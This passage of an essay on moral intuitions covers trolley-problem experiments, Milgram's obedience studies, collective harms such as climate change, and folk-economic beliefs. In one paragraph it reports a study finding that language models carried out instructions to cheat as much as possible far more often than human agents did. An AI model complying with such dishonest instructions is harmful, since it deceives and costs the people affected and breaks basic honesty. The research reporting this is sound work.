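Personal force mattered only when Joe intended the harm. Among the versions in the lower half of the table, it lowered the average rating from about 5.9 to 4.98 when the harm was intended. When the harm was not intended, the average was slightly higher with personal force, but the difference could be due to chance. Greene and colleagues then reanalyzed judgments of 19 other dilemmas and again found that personal force affected judgments only of intended harm. In those dilemmas, however, people judged intended harm more severely than unintended harm even when there was no personal force.

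Personal force can't be the whole explanation. The trapdoor versions and the version where the man's body stops the trolley on the loop all involve intended harm without personal force, yet people rated the trapdoor versions almost a point lower. Greene and colleagues suggest that dropping a man onto the tracks may seem like an extra injury. In *Solving the Trolley Problem*, Greene (2016) acknowledges that the theory is only an approximation, but he knew of none that fit the data better.

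Participants might also have doubted that a man with a backpack could stop a trolley, so the researchers asked them what they thought would really happen. People who expected a worse outcome than the story described judged Joe more harshly. But Greene (2010) reports in his unfinished *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker* that adjusting for these expectations narrowed the gap between the standard switch and footbridge cases by only about 10 percent.

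### The same cases in other countries

In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiments in 45 countries, which they grouped into Eastern, Southern and Western clusters. People in all three clusters judged harm more severely when it involved personal force. Whether this effect depends on intention is less certain in the Eastern and Southern clusters, where the result changed with the rules for excluding participants. Differences between individualist and collectivist cultures explained little about people's judgments.

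*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports 70,000 responses collected through a popular website. On average across countries, 81 percent of participants would turn the trolley in the switch case, 72 percent would turn it onto a loop where a man's body stops it, and 51 percent would push a man off a footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries, but the gap between the loop and the footbridge varied a good deal across countries, more than the gap between the switch and the loop did.

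Americans were much more willing than people in China or Japan to sacrifice one person. That comparison exaggerates the difference between East and West, because the United States was among the most willing Western countries and China and Japan were among the least willing Eastern ones. The participants chose to visit the website, and about a third were young, college-educated men. This may partly explain why half of all participants would push the man, a much larger share than approved of pushing him in New York and Boston.

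One commentator quoted in Daily Nous' *What Is Learned from 70,000 Responses to Trolley Scenarios?* thinks the consistent order supports theories that trace it to an innate mechanism. The consistency makes a purely local custom an unlikely explanation. But children in every country also learn early that pushing people hurts them, so a learned response could be just as widespread.

### Pretend attacks

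In 2012, Fiery Cushman and his colleagues asked volunteers to carry out pretend attacks, such as firing a fake gun into an experimenter's face. Although the volunteers knew that nobody would get hurt, their blood vessels narrowed, a sign of stress, more than those of people who watched the attacks or made equally strenuous but harmless movements. Concern for a victim can't easily explain this, because nobody was hurt and the people who watched reacted less.

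The aversion to violence has extended to at least one modern weapon, the gun. Ancestral foragers had no guns, and pulling a trigger takes no more personal force than flipping a switch. Greene thinks the most promising explanation is that people learn this aversion, much as Railton's teacher came to feel uneasy about harsh criticism. Such unease can persist even when people know that a particular action is harmless.

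On this account, people feel uneasy about guns because they have learned what guns do, and feel little about switches because they flip them every day without hurting anyone. The weak reaction to the switch would then come from each person's own experience, and evolution would explain only the capacity to learn from it. Researchers could test this by studying people who have repeatedly seen a particular button cause harm. If the account is right, those people should find that button hard to press.

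### What pushing reveals about a person

Personal force may matter because other people use it to judge what the agent is like. Someone who can push a man to his death may be dangerous in other ways, so people choosing friends and partners have good reason to notice. Awad and colleagues cite experiments in which people placed less trust in those who approved of sacrificing one person to save several.

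They also compared countries by relational mobility, or how easily people can form new relationships. Where it is low, losing a friend's trust is more serious, and people were less willing to sacrifice anyone. This fits the idea that people worry about how their answers look. But the correlation was about as strong for the switch (0.67) as for the footbridge (0.64), so that worry doesn't explain why pushing seems worse. The trapdoor versions are a problem for the idea too. Standing next to a man and dropping him to his death seems at least as callous as doing it from far away, yet people rated the two about equally.

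Another possibility is that personal force gives the agent more control. Someone who pushes can feel the victim resist and can stop halfway, which isn't possible after flipping a switch. Greene and colleagues acknowledge that this interaction between agent and victim might explain their results better than muscular force does. They asked participants about the likely outcome of Joe's action but not about how much control he had, so we can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

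Railton described a case without personal force, in which a bystander beckons to a man, who steps in front of the trolley. Most of his students disapproved, as they did of pushing, and he concluded that their intuitions tracked what sort of person would do such a thing. Later researchers controlled for a confound that had probably influenced his results and found that personal force still affected people's judgments. Judgments of character may well contribute, but there is less evidence for their effect than for that of personal force.

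The victim dies whether the killer pushes him or uses a switch, even if observers are right to think worse of someone who pushes. Personal force is therefore irrelevant if equal lives deserve equal weight. Greene thinks most people would agree on reflection, because if a friend at the tracks asked for advice, nobody would answer that it depends on whether the friend has to push.

Philosophers who have had time to reflect still treat the two original cases differently. PhilPeople's *Trolley problem* reports that in a 2020 survey, 63 percent accepted or leaned toward turning the trolley and 13 percent toward leaving it alone. PhilPeople's *Footbridge* reports 22 percent in favor of pushing the man and 56 percent against. These philosophers may be objecting to using a man's death as a means. The survey had no trapdoor case, which would be needed to show whether they also care about personal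 force.

Anyone who decides that personal force is irrelevant still has to choose which judgment to change. Greene would approve of more sacrifices. But the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who made the footbridge case famous, argued in 2008 that a bystander may not turn the trolley either. People who worry about remote weapons likewise tend to trust the reluctance to attack by hand, and want others to feel the same reluctance about pressing a button.

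### Distance in Milgram's experiments

People who judge a written story don't have to hurt anyone. In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give another man an electric shock each time he answered a question wrongly, raising the voltage each time up to 450 volts. The man was an actor and received no shocks. Milgram tested 40 people at each of four distances from the man.

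When the man was in another room and participants could hear only his pounding on the wall, 65 percent continued to 450 volts. When they could hear his protests, 62.5 percent did. The share fell to 40 percent when he sat in the same room, and to 30 percent when participants had to force his hand onto a metal plate to shock him.

Distance mattered in Milgram's experiments but not in the trolley experiments. The effect may come from what the person doing the harm sees and hears. Readers of a trolley story see and hear the same things whether the switch is near or far, while Milgram's participants could see the man's pain only when he was in the room, where he could also see them. Forcing the man's hand onto the plate added personal force, but the number who obeyed fell only from 16 out of 40 to 12, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

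The psychologist Gina Perry later found in Milgram's archive that many participants had doubted the shocks were real. Such doubts were probably easier to hold when the man was out of sight, which could explain some of the effect of distance. Distance from the experimenter also mattered. When he gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth of participants obeyed to the end.

Participants in Milgram's experiments were most obedient when someone else pressed the switch. He gave 40 people a supporting task while an accomplice posing as another volunteer delivered the shocks, and 37 of them continued to the end. Sharing the work also let each person feel less responsible, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of not pressing the switch oneself.

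Few ethics committees would now allow a repeat of the full procedure. In 2017, Abraham Rutchick and his colleagues instead asked people to operate a machine that appeared to kill insects, either from beside it or from another room over a video link. People in the other room chose to kill more insects. This is better evidence about distance, because nobody had to overhear protests or face the victim's anger, but reluctance to kill an insect may be a poor guide to reluctance to kill a person.

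### Drone crews

Drone crews fire missiles from bases thousands of miles away, so killing should trouble them little if distance removed the aversion to it. The psychologist Wayne Chappelle and his colleagues surveyed 1,084 US Air Force drone operators for a 2014 study, and 4.3 percent reported symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. The researchers compared this with rates of 10 to 18 percent among troops returning from deployment, who had faced danger themselves. In 2013, Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared the medical records of 709 drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. After adjusting for differences such as age and earlier diagnoses, they found similar rates of mental health problems in the two groups.

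These studies show that some people who kill by remote control are distressed, but they don't show how much of the distress comes from killing. Operators also blame long hours, changing shifts and too few staff. Pilots of crewed aircraft attack from a distance too, so they aren't a comparison group for killing at close range. Some operators may also hide symptoms that could end their flying careers.

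Drone operators can see a target well from far away. They may watch a man for days, see him with his family, and look at the bodies after a strike. Their distress is to be expected if people respond to what they can see and hear. But distress after a strike doesn't show that they were reluctant to launch it. Measuring reluctance would require comparing how often drone crews hesitate or refuse with how often soldiers do when they see their targets just as clearly from nearby.

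### Cheating through a machine

People can also use machines to do wrong without violence. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Nils Köbis and colleagues reported 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people earned more money for reporting higher die rolls. When they reported the rolls themselves, about 95 percent were honest.

Other participants had a computer program report their die rolls for them. About 75 percent stayed honest when they had to give the program explicit rules, such as what to report after rolling a two. No more than 16 percent did when they only had to set a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, which let them get the money without spelling out a lie.

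An evolved aversion to bodily attack can't explain this, because nobody was in physical danger. Greene mentions similar results for other nonviolent harms, such as people objecting less when a company unfairly raises the price of a cancer drug indirectly. The preference for indirect wrongdoing therefore extends beyond harms that involve personal force, and may have more to do with how easily people can avoid thinking of themselves as wrongdoers.

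A manager can also avoid telling anyone to lie without using a machine, by setting an impossible sales target and not asking how his staff met it. When Köbis's participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, they didn't always ask for more cheating from a machine than from a person. The larger difference was that the language models were far more likely than human agents to carry out an instruction to cheat as much as possible. Warnings against cheating usually reduced this without eliminating it. Delegating to a machine can therefore lead to more cheating even when people don't ask for more, because a human agent might have refused.

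## Harms to which many people each contribute a little

Someone who goes for a drive for fun adds carbon dioxide to the atmosphere. That carbon dioxide and everyone else's emissions together raise temperatures, and the added heat will kill some people. The driver doesn't want these deaths and will never learn who the victims are. Several writers think people feel little guilt about such harms because moral feelings evolved to deal with other kinds of harm.

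### Why climate change may not feel like a wrong

The philosopher Dale Jamieson illustrates the problem with several versions of a story about a bicycle. In the first, Jack steals Jill's bicycle and has plainly wronged her. In another, Jack and many strangers each take one part of the bicycle. In another, Jack orders a used bicycle from a shop, which leads to the theft of Jill's on another continent. In the last, Jack and many people he has never met act independently in ways that prevent large numbers of future people in another part of the world from ever having bicycles. This version has by far the most victims, but Jamieson thinks few people would see it as a moral problem.

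The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued in 2006 that people respond most strongly to threats that are intentional, morally offensive, immediate and sudden, and that climate change is none of these. In a 2012 review, Ezra Markowitz and Azim Shariff added that climate change is abstract, that its victims seem far away, and that people made to feel guilty tend to defend themselves. They relied largely on research about other subjects, so their list is better read as hypotheses about climate change.

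The hypothesis about intention fits the trolley experiments, in which people judged intended deaths more severely than unintended ones. The lack of an identifiable victim probably matters less, because large studies have mostly failed to find that people give more to identified victims.

In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), Persson and Savulescu argue that people evolved to care mainly about a small circle of people and the near future. They also think people feel responsible for a harm in proportion to how much of it they cause, so someone who is one of billions of contributors hardly feels responsible at all. They doubt that such voters will accept the sacrifices needed to limit climate change, and they recommend research into moral enhancement, including drugs that might make people more altruistic. Critics of mismatch claims reply that moral dispositions change with the norms people grow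 up under. Another problem is that greater altruism wouldn't stop someone from driving if she believed that her own emissions harmed nobody.

### The Sunday drive and the harmless torturers

In 2005 the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong considered a long list of moral principles and found none that showed it would be wrong for him to drive a gas-guzzling car on a sunny Sunday just for pleasure. He argued that the planet would warm whether or not he went, and that his exhaust alone would not warm it. He compared the drive to pouring a quart of water into a river that is about to flood anyway. He still thought climate change was a serious moral problem, but he thought governments had to solve it and individuals should press them to do so.

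Sinnott-Armstrong thought people can do wrong even when the harm would happen without them. Suppose five people are pushing a car off a cliff with a passenger locked inside, and three would be enough. A sixth person who joins in does wrong, partly because, unlike the Sunday driver, he means to cause harm.

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit described a case in which the same excuse sounds much worse. A thousand torturers used to have one victim each. Each torturer turned a switch a thousand times, and although no single turn made a noticeable difference, his victim ended up in severe pain. Now each torturer presses a button that turns each of the thousand victims' switches once. The victims suffer as much as before, but each torturer can truthfully say that he has made nobody's pain noticeably worse.

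Parfit thought the torturers were still acting wrongly. He argued that an effect can be a harm even if nobody notices it, and that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. However, torturers want their victims to suffer, so some of our disapproval may be a response to their cruelty.

Parfit also suggested that people overlook such effects because, for most of history, they lived in small communities and could affect only a few others, so ignoring tiny effects did little harm. When someone's actions slightly affect millions of people, ignoring those effects may do great harm. If Parfit is right, the mistake comes from a rule of thumb that was once accurate enough, and even people who care deeply about others can make it.

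### One chicken in twenty-five

The philosopher Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that one person's contribution matters because it might trigger a large effect. Suppose a shop orders another crate of 25 chickens each time it sells 25. Most purchases don't change how many chickens a farm raises, but a customer who doesn't know the day's total has a 1 in 25 chance of making a difference of 25 chickens. The expected effect of buying one is

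(1/25 × 25) + (24/25 × 0) = 1 chicken.

Whether a customer's purchase changes the shop's order depends on the day's total, not on the customer's place in line. If the shop sells exactly 150 chickens, it orders six crates, and had any one of the 150 customers stayed away, it would have ordered five. If it sells 67, it orders two crates, and no single customer could have changed that, including the one who bought the 50th chicken. Kagan assumes that the total is as likely to be an exact multiple of 25 as to leave any given remainder, so the chance that a purchase changes the order is 1 in 25. The expected effect is the same for any crate size. With crates of 100, the chance is 1 in 100 and the effect is 100 chickens.

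If a chicken's suffering on a factory farm outweighs the pleasure of eating it, buying the chicken does more harm than good on average. This is a reply to someone who accepts that consequences matter but thinks her own purchase has none. It wouldn't persuade someone who thinks a chicken's suffering is unimportant.

In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) objects that people often know enough to rule out Kagan's odds. He imagines a seller who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sells more than 18,000, he will print 25,000 the next month. By Kagan's reasoning, a customer would have a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 more shirts to be printed, or one shirt on average. But sales have never come near 18,000, so the chance that this customer's purchase is the 18,001st is far smaller. If it were 1 in 5 million,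 the expected effect would be a thousandth of a shirt.

Budolfson thinks real supply chains work in much the same way. Shops and wholesalers throw out some meat or sell it for dog food, and this slack absorbs small changes in demand. Many ranchers raise as many cattle as their land and budget allow, so a one-cent change in the price of beef would hardly affect the size of their herds.

Kagan accepts that a customer who knows her purchase won't affect the order does no harm by buying, but he and Budolfson disagree about how often customers know this. Waste alone doesn't settle the disagreement, because a grocer who orders a tenth more chickens than she sold last week wastes some every week, yet one fewer sale still reduces her next order by about one. Budolfson's objection is strong when the next trigger is known to be far away, as in Richard's case, but weaker when a shop has many triggers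 close together and customers can't tell how near they are to the next one.

Budolfson also points out an odd consequence of judging purchases this way. If factory farmers raised and wasted so many extra animals that no single purchase made any difference, buying their meat would count as harmless, even though the farmers had become crueler.

### When no single step is noticeable

Kagan's argument about triggers doesn't apply directly to the torturers, because none of them seems to have even a small chance of causing noticeable pain. Kagan replies that such a case is impossible. He imagines turning on a machine's 1,000 switches one at a time and asking the victim after each one whether he is in pain. The victim says no when all the switches are off and yes when they are all on. If every step felt exactly like the one before, his answer could never change. At least one step must therefore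 feel different, and anyone who flips a switch might be causing that step.

The philosopher Julia Nefsky, who calls this the "Problem of Collective Harm", disputed the argument in 2011. A person can go bald without the loss of any one hair making him bald, and some harms may likewise have no exact point at which they begin. The blog post *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) replies that either many contributions each make a very small difference or a few each make a large one, and that the expected harm is much the same either way.

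Nefsky was still doubtful in a later survey of the debate. According to *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), she distinguished acts that have an extremely small chance of mattering from acts that have a chance of making only a tiny difference, and thought that expected value didn't deal adequately with either. She thinks people can have a reason to help bring about a result even if their own act won't change it. For example, a volunteer who joins a large search party for a lost child may be helping even if the others would have found the child without her.

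### Deaths per tonne of carbon dioxide

The effect of emissions depends less on crossing a threshold than the effect of ordering chicken does. Burning a gallon of gasoline puts about 9 kilograms of carbon dioxide into the air regardless of what other people do, and warming rises roughly in proportion to total emissions. The remaining question is how much harm a small amount does.

One way to estimate the harm one person's emissions do is to divide the total harm of climate change by total emissions and multiply by that person's emissions. Gesang, in *Utilitarianism and Heuristics*, objects that this isn't an expected-value calculation, because it leaves out how likely the person's emissions are to have any effect. Kagan similarly objects to giving everyone an equal share of a result. If five people together save 25 lives when four would have been enough, the fifth person's share is five lives,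 even though she saved nobody and would have done more good by rescuing someone elsewhere.

The relevant quantity is the effect of one more tonne of carbon dioxide. In 2021 the economist Daniel Bressler used a model of the economy and climate to estimate that each additional tonne emitted in 2020 would cause 0.000226 deaths by 2100. That is one death for every 4,434 tonnes, about as much as three and a half average Americans emit in their lifetimes.

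If the Sunday drive uses three gallons of gasoline, it emits about 27 kilograms of carbon dioxide and causes about 0.000006 expected deaths. US agencies typically value preventing a death at around $10 million. At that value, the drive does about $60 of harm, probably more than the fuel cost.

The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. In Bressler's main scenario, the world warms by 4.1°C by 2100, and the estimate falls by about half in a scenario with much lower emissions. He counted deaths from heat, minus the deaths that milder winters would prevent, and left out deaths from floods, failed harvests and war. His lowest estimate is below zero, meaning that warming would prevent more deaths than it causes, and his highest is three times the central one. The belief that one drive makes no difference is therefore probably false, but the difference is small and uncertain.

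### Killing mice together

In a laboratory experiment, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested what people do when they have good reason to think their choice won't matter. They gave 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, a choice between receiving money and saving the lives of mice. The participants first watched a video of mice dying in gas. Then 124 of them could each take €10 and have one mouse gassed, or take nothing and let it live, and 46.0 percent of them took the money.

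The other 128 decided in groups of eight, each with eight mice. Anyone who chose the money received €10, but if even one person in the group did, all eight mice died. Of these participants, 58.6 percent took the money, and every mouse died. The laboratory would have killed the mice anyway because it had no use for them, but participants learned this only afterwards.

The difference in behavior was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), though Falk and colleagues found the same pattern when people chose between €10 for themselves and €15 for children with cancer. The group rule caused more of the deaths than the change in behavior did. If people in groups had taken the money only as often as people deciding alone, the chance that all eight members would refuse it would have been 0.7 percent (0.54⁸), so almost all the mice would still have died.

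Participants who took the money in groups may have judged the consequences correctly. The chance that the seven other members would all refuse was about 0.414⁷, or 0.2 percent, so refusing saved about 0.017 mice on average. Someone deciding alone saved one mouse by refusing. As in Budolfson's T-shirt case, the average harm per person is a poor estimate of the harm one person can prevent.

Participants who thought they were less likely to be decisive took the money more often. They gave these estimates after choosing, so some may have picked a low number to excuse taking the money. That is probably not the whole explanation, because people who only read about the charity experiment made similar estimates. Most participants overestimated their influence. About half thought there was more than a 10 percent chance that everyone else in their group would refuse.

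Sharing the responsibility weakened people's reluctance to kill but did not come close to removing it. More than two in five participants in groups still gave up €10 for a very small chance of saving the mice. Falk and colleagues estimate that 13.6 percent of people would refuse the money whatever they expected others to do.

### What people say they would pay

Many people say they are willing to pay to limit climate change, which would be unlikely if moral feeling barely responded to it. Peter Andre and his colleagues asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming, and 69 percent said yes. The share averaged 78 percent in the poorest fifth of countries and 62 percent in the richest fifth. Overall, 86 percent thought people in their country should try to fight global warming, and 89 percent wanted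 their government to do more.

On average, people guessed that 43 percent of others in their country would give 1 percent, and the average guess was too low in all 125 countries.

People who guessed that a larger share of others were willing to pay were more willing to pay themselves. For each extra percentage point in someone's guess, their chance of contributing was 0.46 points higher. If the guess caused the willingness, correcting the 26-point error would raise willingness by about 12 points. But people may instead guess that others are willing because they are willing themselves.

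Andre and his colleagues had checked in the United States whether people's answers matched their behavior. People who said they would give up 1 percent of their income to fight climate change gave 43 percent more to a climate charity than people who said they wouldn't. The answers are therefore related to actual giving, but this difference doesn't show that people would give up 1 percent of their income.

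Kevin Tiede and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly with surveys of more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States. In one survey, 37 percent of participants said they would give 1 percent of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, but only 4 percent did so when they had the chance (Milligan 2026, *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action*). Participants slightly underestimated how many would say yes, guessing 34 percent, and greatly overestimated how many would give, guessing 23 percent.

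Tiede and his colleagues found that people overestimated small percentages and underestimated large ones on many questions, probably because it is hard to judge what large groups think or do. That could explain much of the worldwide error even if people are not especially cynical about others' morals.

In two further surveys, the researchers told some participants that 68 percent of people were willing to give and others that 4 percent had given. Milligan reports that the higher figure increased people's stated willingness to give, but neither figure clearly changed how much they gave. The University of Exeter's *Learning about public consensus on climate change* describes another study, using German data, in which hearing about widespread public support had little effect on people's own beliefs or intentions. Correcting mistaken beliefs about other people therefore seems unlikely to achieve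 much by itself.

### Weak concern, high cost or weak institutions

These studies measured what people would give and do, which is an imperfect guide to whether they think emissions are wrong. Someone may think climate change is a serious wrong and still not trust a particular charity to prevent it. Tiede also suggests that more people might give if they had more time and could choose where the money went. The University of Erfurt, where he works, says that practical obstacles and not knowing which measures work may matter more than a lack of support.

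A person can also reasonably refuse to pay alone but vote for a tax that everyone pays. Her own 1 percent would prevent very little warming, while the tax would prevent much more and cost her the same. The 89 percent who want their government to do more may be reasoning this way. This reasoning is close to Sinnott-Armstrong's advice, and it holds even if the drive does some harm.

Shared harms are also possible in small societies. Kagan describes a village that lives off a small lake. One extra fish seems to make no difference, but if several dozen people each take one, the fish die out. Unlike drivers, however, the villagers can watch one another's catches and agree on a limit.

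In the 1970s, chemists warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Nobody intended this harm, its victims were unknown, much of it lay in the future, and millions of people were contributing to it. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the gases worldwide and have since eliminated nearly all of them, even though the harm had the same features that supposedly make climate change hard to care about.

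But replacing the gases was fairly cheap, and only a few companies made them. Persson and Savulescu could reply that moral concern was strong enough for a cheap solution but is too weak for an expensive one. High cost and weak concern would then be parts of the same explanation, because whether a cost is too high depends partly on how much people care. Researchers could test whether people care unusually little about climate change by comparing how willing they are to prevent two equally large harms at the same cost, one caused by emissions and the other by a deliberate poisoning.

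## Trade, profit and immigration as seen by everyday intuition

People often rely on feelings about loyalty and fairness to judge whether imports make a country poorer, though this is a question of fact. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer and the political scientist Michael Bang Petersen think these feelings evolved for dealings in and between small groups, and that they make some doubtful ideas about modern economies seem obviously true. In *Folk-economic beliefs* (2017), they use the title phrase for views that are common among people who haven't studied economics. Several of these views involve zero-sum belief, the belief that one party's gain must be another's loss.

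### Eight beliefs and their proposed sources

Boyer and Petersen argue that people have separate mental systems for different problems of exchange, such as spotting free-riders, who take a benefit without contributing. Each system responds only to certain cues and produces an intuition, but people are unaware of the steps behind it. Boyer and Petersen trace eight beliefs to these systems.

| Belief | Proposed source |
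|---|---|
| International trade is zero-sum and does harm | Rivalry between coalitions, in which their gain is our loss |
| Immigrants steal jobs | Coalitions and free-rider detection, because newcomers benefit before they contribute |
| Immigrants abuse the welfare system | The same two systems |
| Welfare is necessary, but scroungers abuse it | Free-rider detection, and a readiness to share with the unlucky |
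| Markets harm society | A preference for exchange partners who are known, lasting and not too powerful |
| The profit motive harms general welfare | The same preference |
| Labor is the source of value | Ownership intuitions, which give a thing to whoever worked on it |
| Price controls do what governments intend | Free-rider detection, and the lack of any system that considers where supply comes from |

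On this account, people aren't born with views on topics such as tariffs but form them from claims they hear from politicians, journalists and friends. They remember and repeat the claims that fit their intuitions, so two claims can both spread even if they seem to conflict. For example, the complaints that immigrants take all the jobs and that they live on unemployment benefits both fit the intuition that newcomers are using up something they didn't help to build.

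Intuitions can also leave out a policy's effect on supply. A landlord who raises the rent without improving the apartment looks like a cheat, so a legal limit on rents seems like a fair remedy. Economists worry that such limits discourage people from building and renting out apartments, though they disagree about how much. Boyer and Petersen think no evolved system is sensitive to this, because how foragers divided their food had little effect on how much they hunted.

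Their best evidence concerns welfare. Petersen and Lene Aarøe compared Americans with Scandinavians, who have much more generous welfare systems and usually support them more strongly. When participants read two sentences indicating that a particular recipient was lazy or unlucky, the difference between the countries disappeared. This suggests that people in both places respond to the same cue. But they may have learned this response, since both groups grew up in rich societies where most adults work for wages. Boyer and Petersen acknowledge that nobody had directly tested their explanations of beliefs about markets and regulation.

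### From a headline to a conclusion

Boyer and Petersen explain hostility to imports by imagining the headline "China sells more to the U.S. than to Russia". An American reader thinks of nations as rival groups and assumes that when one rival gains, the other loses. Since China is gaining money from these sales, she concludes that the United States must be losing. When a politician later tells her that imports are making the country poorer, the claim sounds right to her.

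Rivalry alone can't produce this conclusion, because the United States gains the goods. Foragers who came home from a raid with their neighbors' tools would have thought they had won. The reader must also assume that whoever ends up with the money wins.

An example with invented numbers shows how both countries can gain from trade. A rich country has 100 workers, who can each produce 10 tonnes of wheat or 10 rolls of cloth a year. A poor country has 400 workers, who can each produce 1 tonne of wheat or 3 rolls of cloth. Without trade, half the workers in each country grow wheat and half make cloth. With trade, everyone in the rich country grows wheat, everyone in the poor country makes cloth, and the poor country exchanges 600 rolls of cloth for 300 tonnes of wheat.

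| | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
| Without trade | 500 tonnes, 500 rolls | 200 tonnes, 600 rolls |
| With trade | 700 tonnes, 600 rolls | 300 tonnes, 600 rolls |

After trading, the rich country has more of both goods than before, and the poor country has more wheat and as much cloth. Both can gain because the rich country gives up a tonne of wheat for each roll of cloth it makes, while the poor country gives up only a third of a tonne. Both benefit if a roll trades for any amount of wheat between those two figures. The rich country gains by importing cloth even though its workers are better at making it than workers in the poor country. Many people think a country can't benefit from importing something it could make itself.

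Some people in each country can still lose. Before trade, a clothmaker in the rich country could exchange her 10 rolls for 10 tonnes of wheat. Now she gets only 5 tonnes for them, so she is worse off unless she can become a farmer. In the poor country, a farmer's tonne of wheat used to buy 3 rolls of cloth and now buys 2. Each country as a whole has gained enough to compensate the people who lose, but trade doesn't ensure that anyone compensates them.

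The real losses from trade can be large. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and their colleagues estimated in 2016 that growing competition from Chinese imports eliminated between 2.0 and 2.4 million jobs in the United States from 1999 to 2011. A worker who lost one of those jobs may be right that imports made her poorer, even if she is wrong that they made the country poorer. Someone else may know that the country gained and still oppose the imports because he cares more about the people who lost their jobs than about cheaper goods for everyone. That is a moral judgment, and learning economics wouldn't show him that it was mistaken.

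### Doubting that buyers gain

*Win–Win Denial* (Johnson, Zhang and Keil, 2021) studied exchanges that involve no nations or rival groups. In 12 studies, participants read about simple transactions and judged whether each person ended up better or worse off. In one transaction, Sam pays Matt $33,000 for a Toyota. About 52 percent thought both men gained, and almost 40 percent thought only Matt did. On average, participants thought Matt was clearly better off (+3.09) and Sam was no better or worse off (−0.02).

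*Win–Win Denial* found similar results for small purchases. Fewer than half of participants thought that the buyer and seller both gained when Mary paid $2 for a chocolate bar or Jenny paid $8 for olive oil. About 60 percent thought so for a $15 haircut.

Johnson and colleagues think people make two main mistakes. They treat money as wealth rather than as a means of getting things, and they don't consider that the buyer must have had a reason to buy. In an earlier version of the research, people often thought that neither party gained from a swap of goods without money, which fits the first mistake. Giving a reason for the purchase made people much more likely to think that both sides gained, which fits the second. Some participants may also have taken "better off" to mean "richer". Sam exchanged $33,000 for a car worth about that much, so they could reasonably say that his wealth hadn't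 changed.

Johnson also tested a prediction by Boyer and Petersen that people object to trade mainly when it crosses a boundary between rival groups. Americans would then worry about China's prosperity but not think that development in Vermont damages Texas. Johnson found that people thought Arizona lost out to Iowa when Arizonans bought shoes from there, and lost more when the shoes came from Thailand. Rivalry between nations may therefore strengthen the belief that trade is zero-sum, but people also hold that belief where there is little rivalry.

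People are similarly suspicious of profit. In experiments that Amit Bhattacharjee, Jason Dana and Jonathan Baron published in 2017, participants thought an organization did more harm when they were told it was for-profit rather than non-profit. They became less suspicious when they thought about the long run, in which a company that cheats its customers may lose them. Like the experiments on buyers, this suggests that people often overlook others' incentives but can take them into account when prompted.

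### Current experience as an alternative explanation

Bhattacharjee and Dana (2018), in *Not all folk-economic beliefs are best understood through our ancestral past*, argue that some folk-economic beliefs make more sense as responses to the exchanges people take part in now. Bargaining is a good example. Suppose Sam would pay up to $36,000 for Matt's car and Matt would accept as little as $31,000. At $33,000, Sam gains $3,000 and Matt gains $2,000. But every extra dollar on the price moves a dollar from Sam to Matt, so while they bargain, one man's gain is the other's loss. Someone who has often bargained with car dealers could easily conclude that trade works this way, even without an evolved tendency to think so.

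In *Folk-economics* (2018), the philosopher Don Ross suggests that people may apply what they know from their own dealings to whole economies. A family that spends more than it earns gets poorer, for example, so a country that buys more than it sells seems to be getting poorer too. Unlike the evolutionary explanation, this one predicts that people with different experiences of buying and selling will have different views about trade.

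Zero-sum belief was also more accurate in the past, even long after the Pleistocene. For most of the history of farming, output per person hardly grew, and a family that acquired more land usually left less for its neighbors. Parents who taught their children to be wary of a neighbor's good fortune were often giving sound advice. Later generations could have learned the belief from them, in which case the mismatch would be in culture rather than in evolved psychology.

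Boyer and Petersen don't try to judge whether the beliefs are true, because they think a correct belief needs explaining as much as a mistaken one. Conversable Economist's *What are folk economic beliefs* (2026) likewise presents their list as descriptive rather than critical. This is reasonable in a theory of why ideas spread. But a claim of mismatch needs evidence that the response does harm or no longer serves fitness, and a belief that is true for the person who holds it may be harmless and still serve fitness.

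Other commentators objected that several combinations of evolved systems could explain each belief. If hostility to imports could come from rivalry, free-rider detection, or a dislike of anonymous partners, finding the hostility does little to support any one of these explanations. Boyer and Petersen made some predictions that would distinguish between them, such as the one about Vermont and Texas, but had tested few.

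It is also unclear how common these beliefs are. *Do the folk actually hold folk-economic beliefs?* (2018) points out that views on immigration vary widely, and that on balance the evidence suggests people may think immigration is good for the economy.

Economists disagree about who loses from immigration, but they don't think the number of jobs is fixed, because immigrants spend their wages and so create work for other people. In 1980, about 125,000 Cubans came to the United States in a few months, and Miami's labor force grew by about 7 percent. The economist David Card found almost no effect on the wages or unemployment of the city's less-skilled workers. George Borjas later reported that wages had fallen steeply for men who hadn't finished high school, but other economists attributed the fall to a change in which men the survey sampled.

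### Family history and zero-sum belief

The economists Sahil Chinoy, Nathan Nunn, Sandra Sequeira and Stefanie Stantcheva surveyed 20,400 US residents for a study they first released in 2023. They asked whether gains for one ethnic group, income class or country generally come at the expense of others, and whether gains for non-citizens come at the expense of citizens. They also asked participants about their parents' and grandparents' lives.

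People were less likely to see the world as zero-sum if their families had become better off over the generations, if they had immigrant ancestors, or if their families had lived in places with many immigrants. Descendants of enslaved people were more likely to hold zero-sum beliefs, as were people whose ancestors had lived where slavery was common. People with stronger zero-sum beliefs tended to favor redistribution and affirmative action, which the left usually supports, and also stricter limits on immigration, which the right usually supports.

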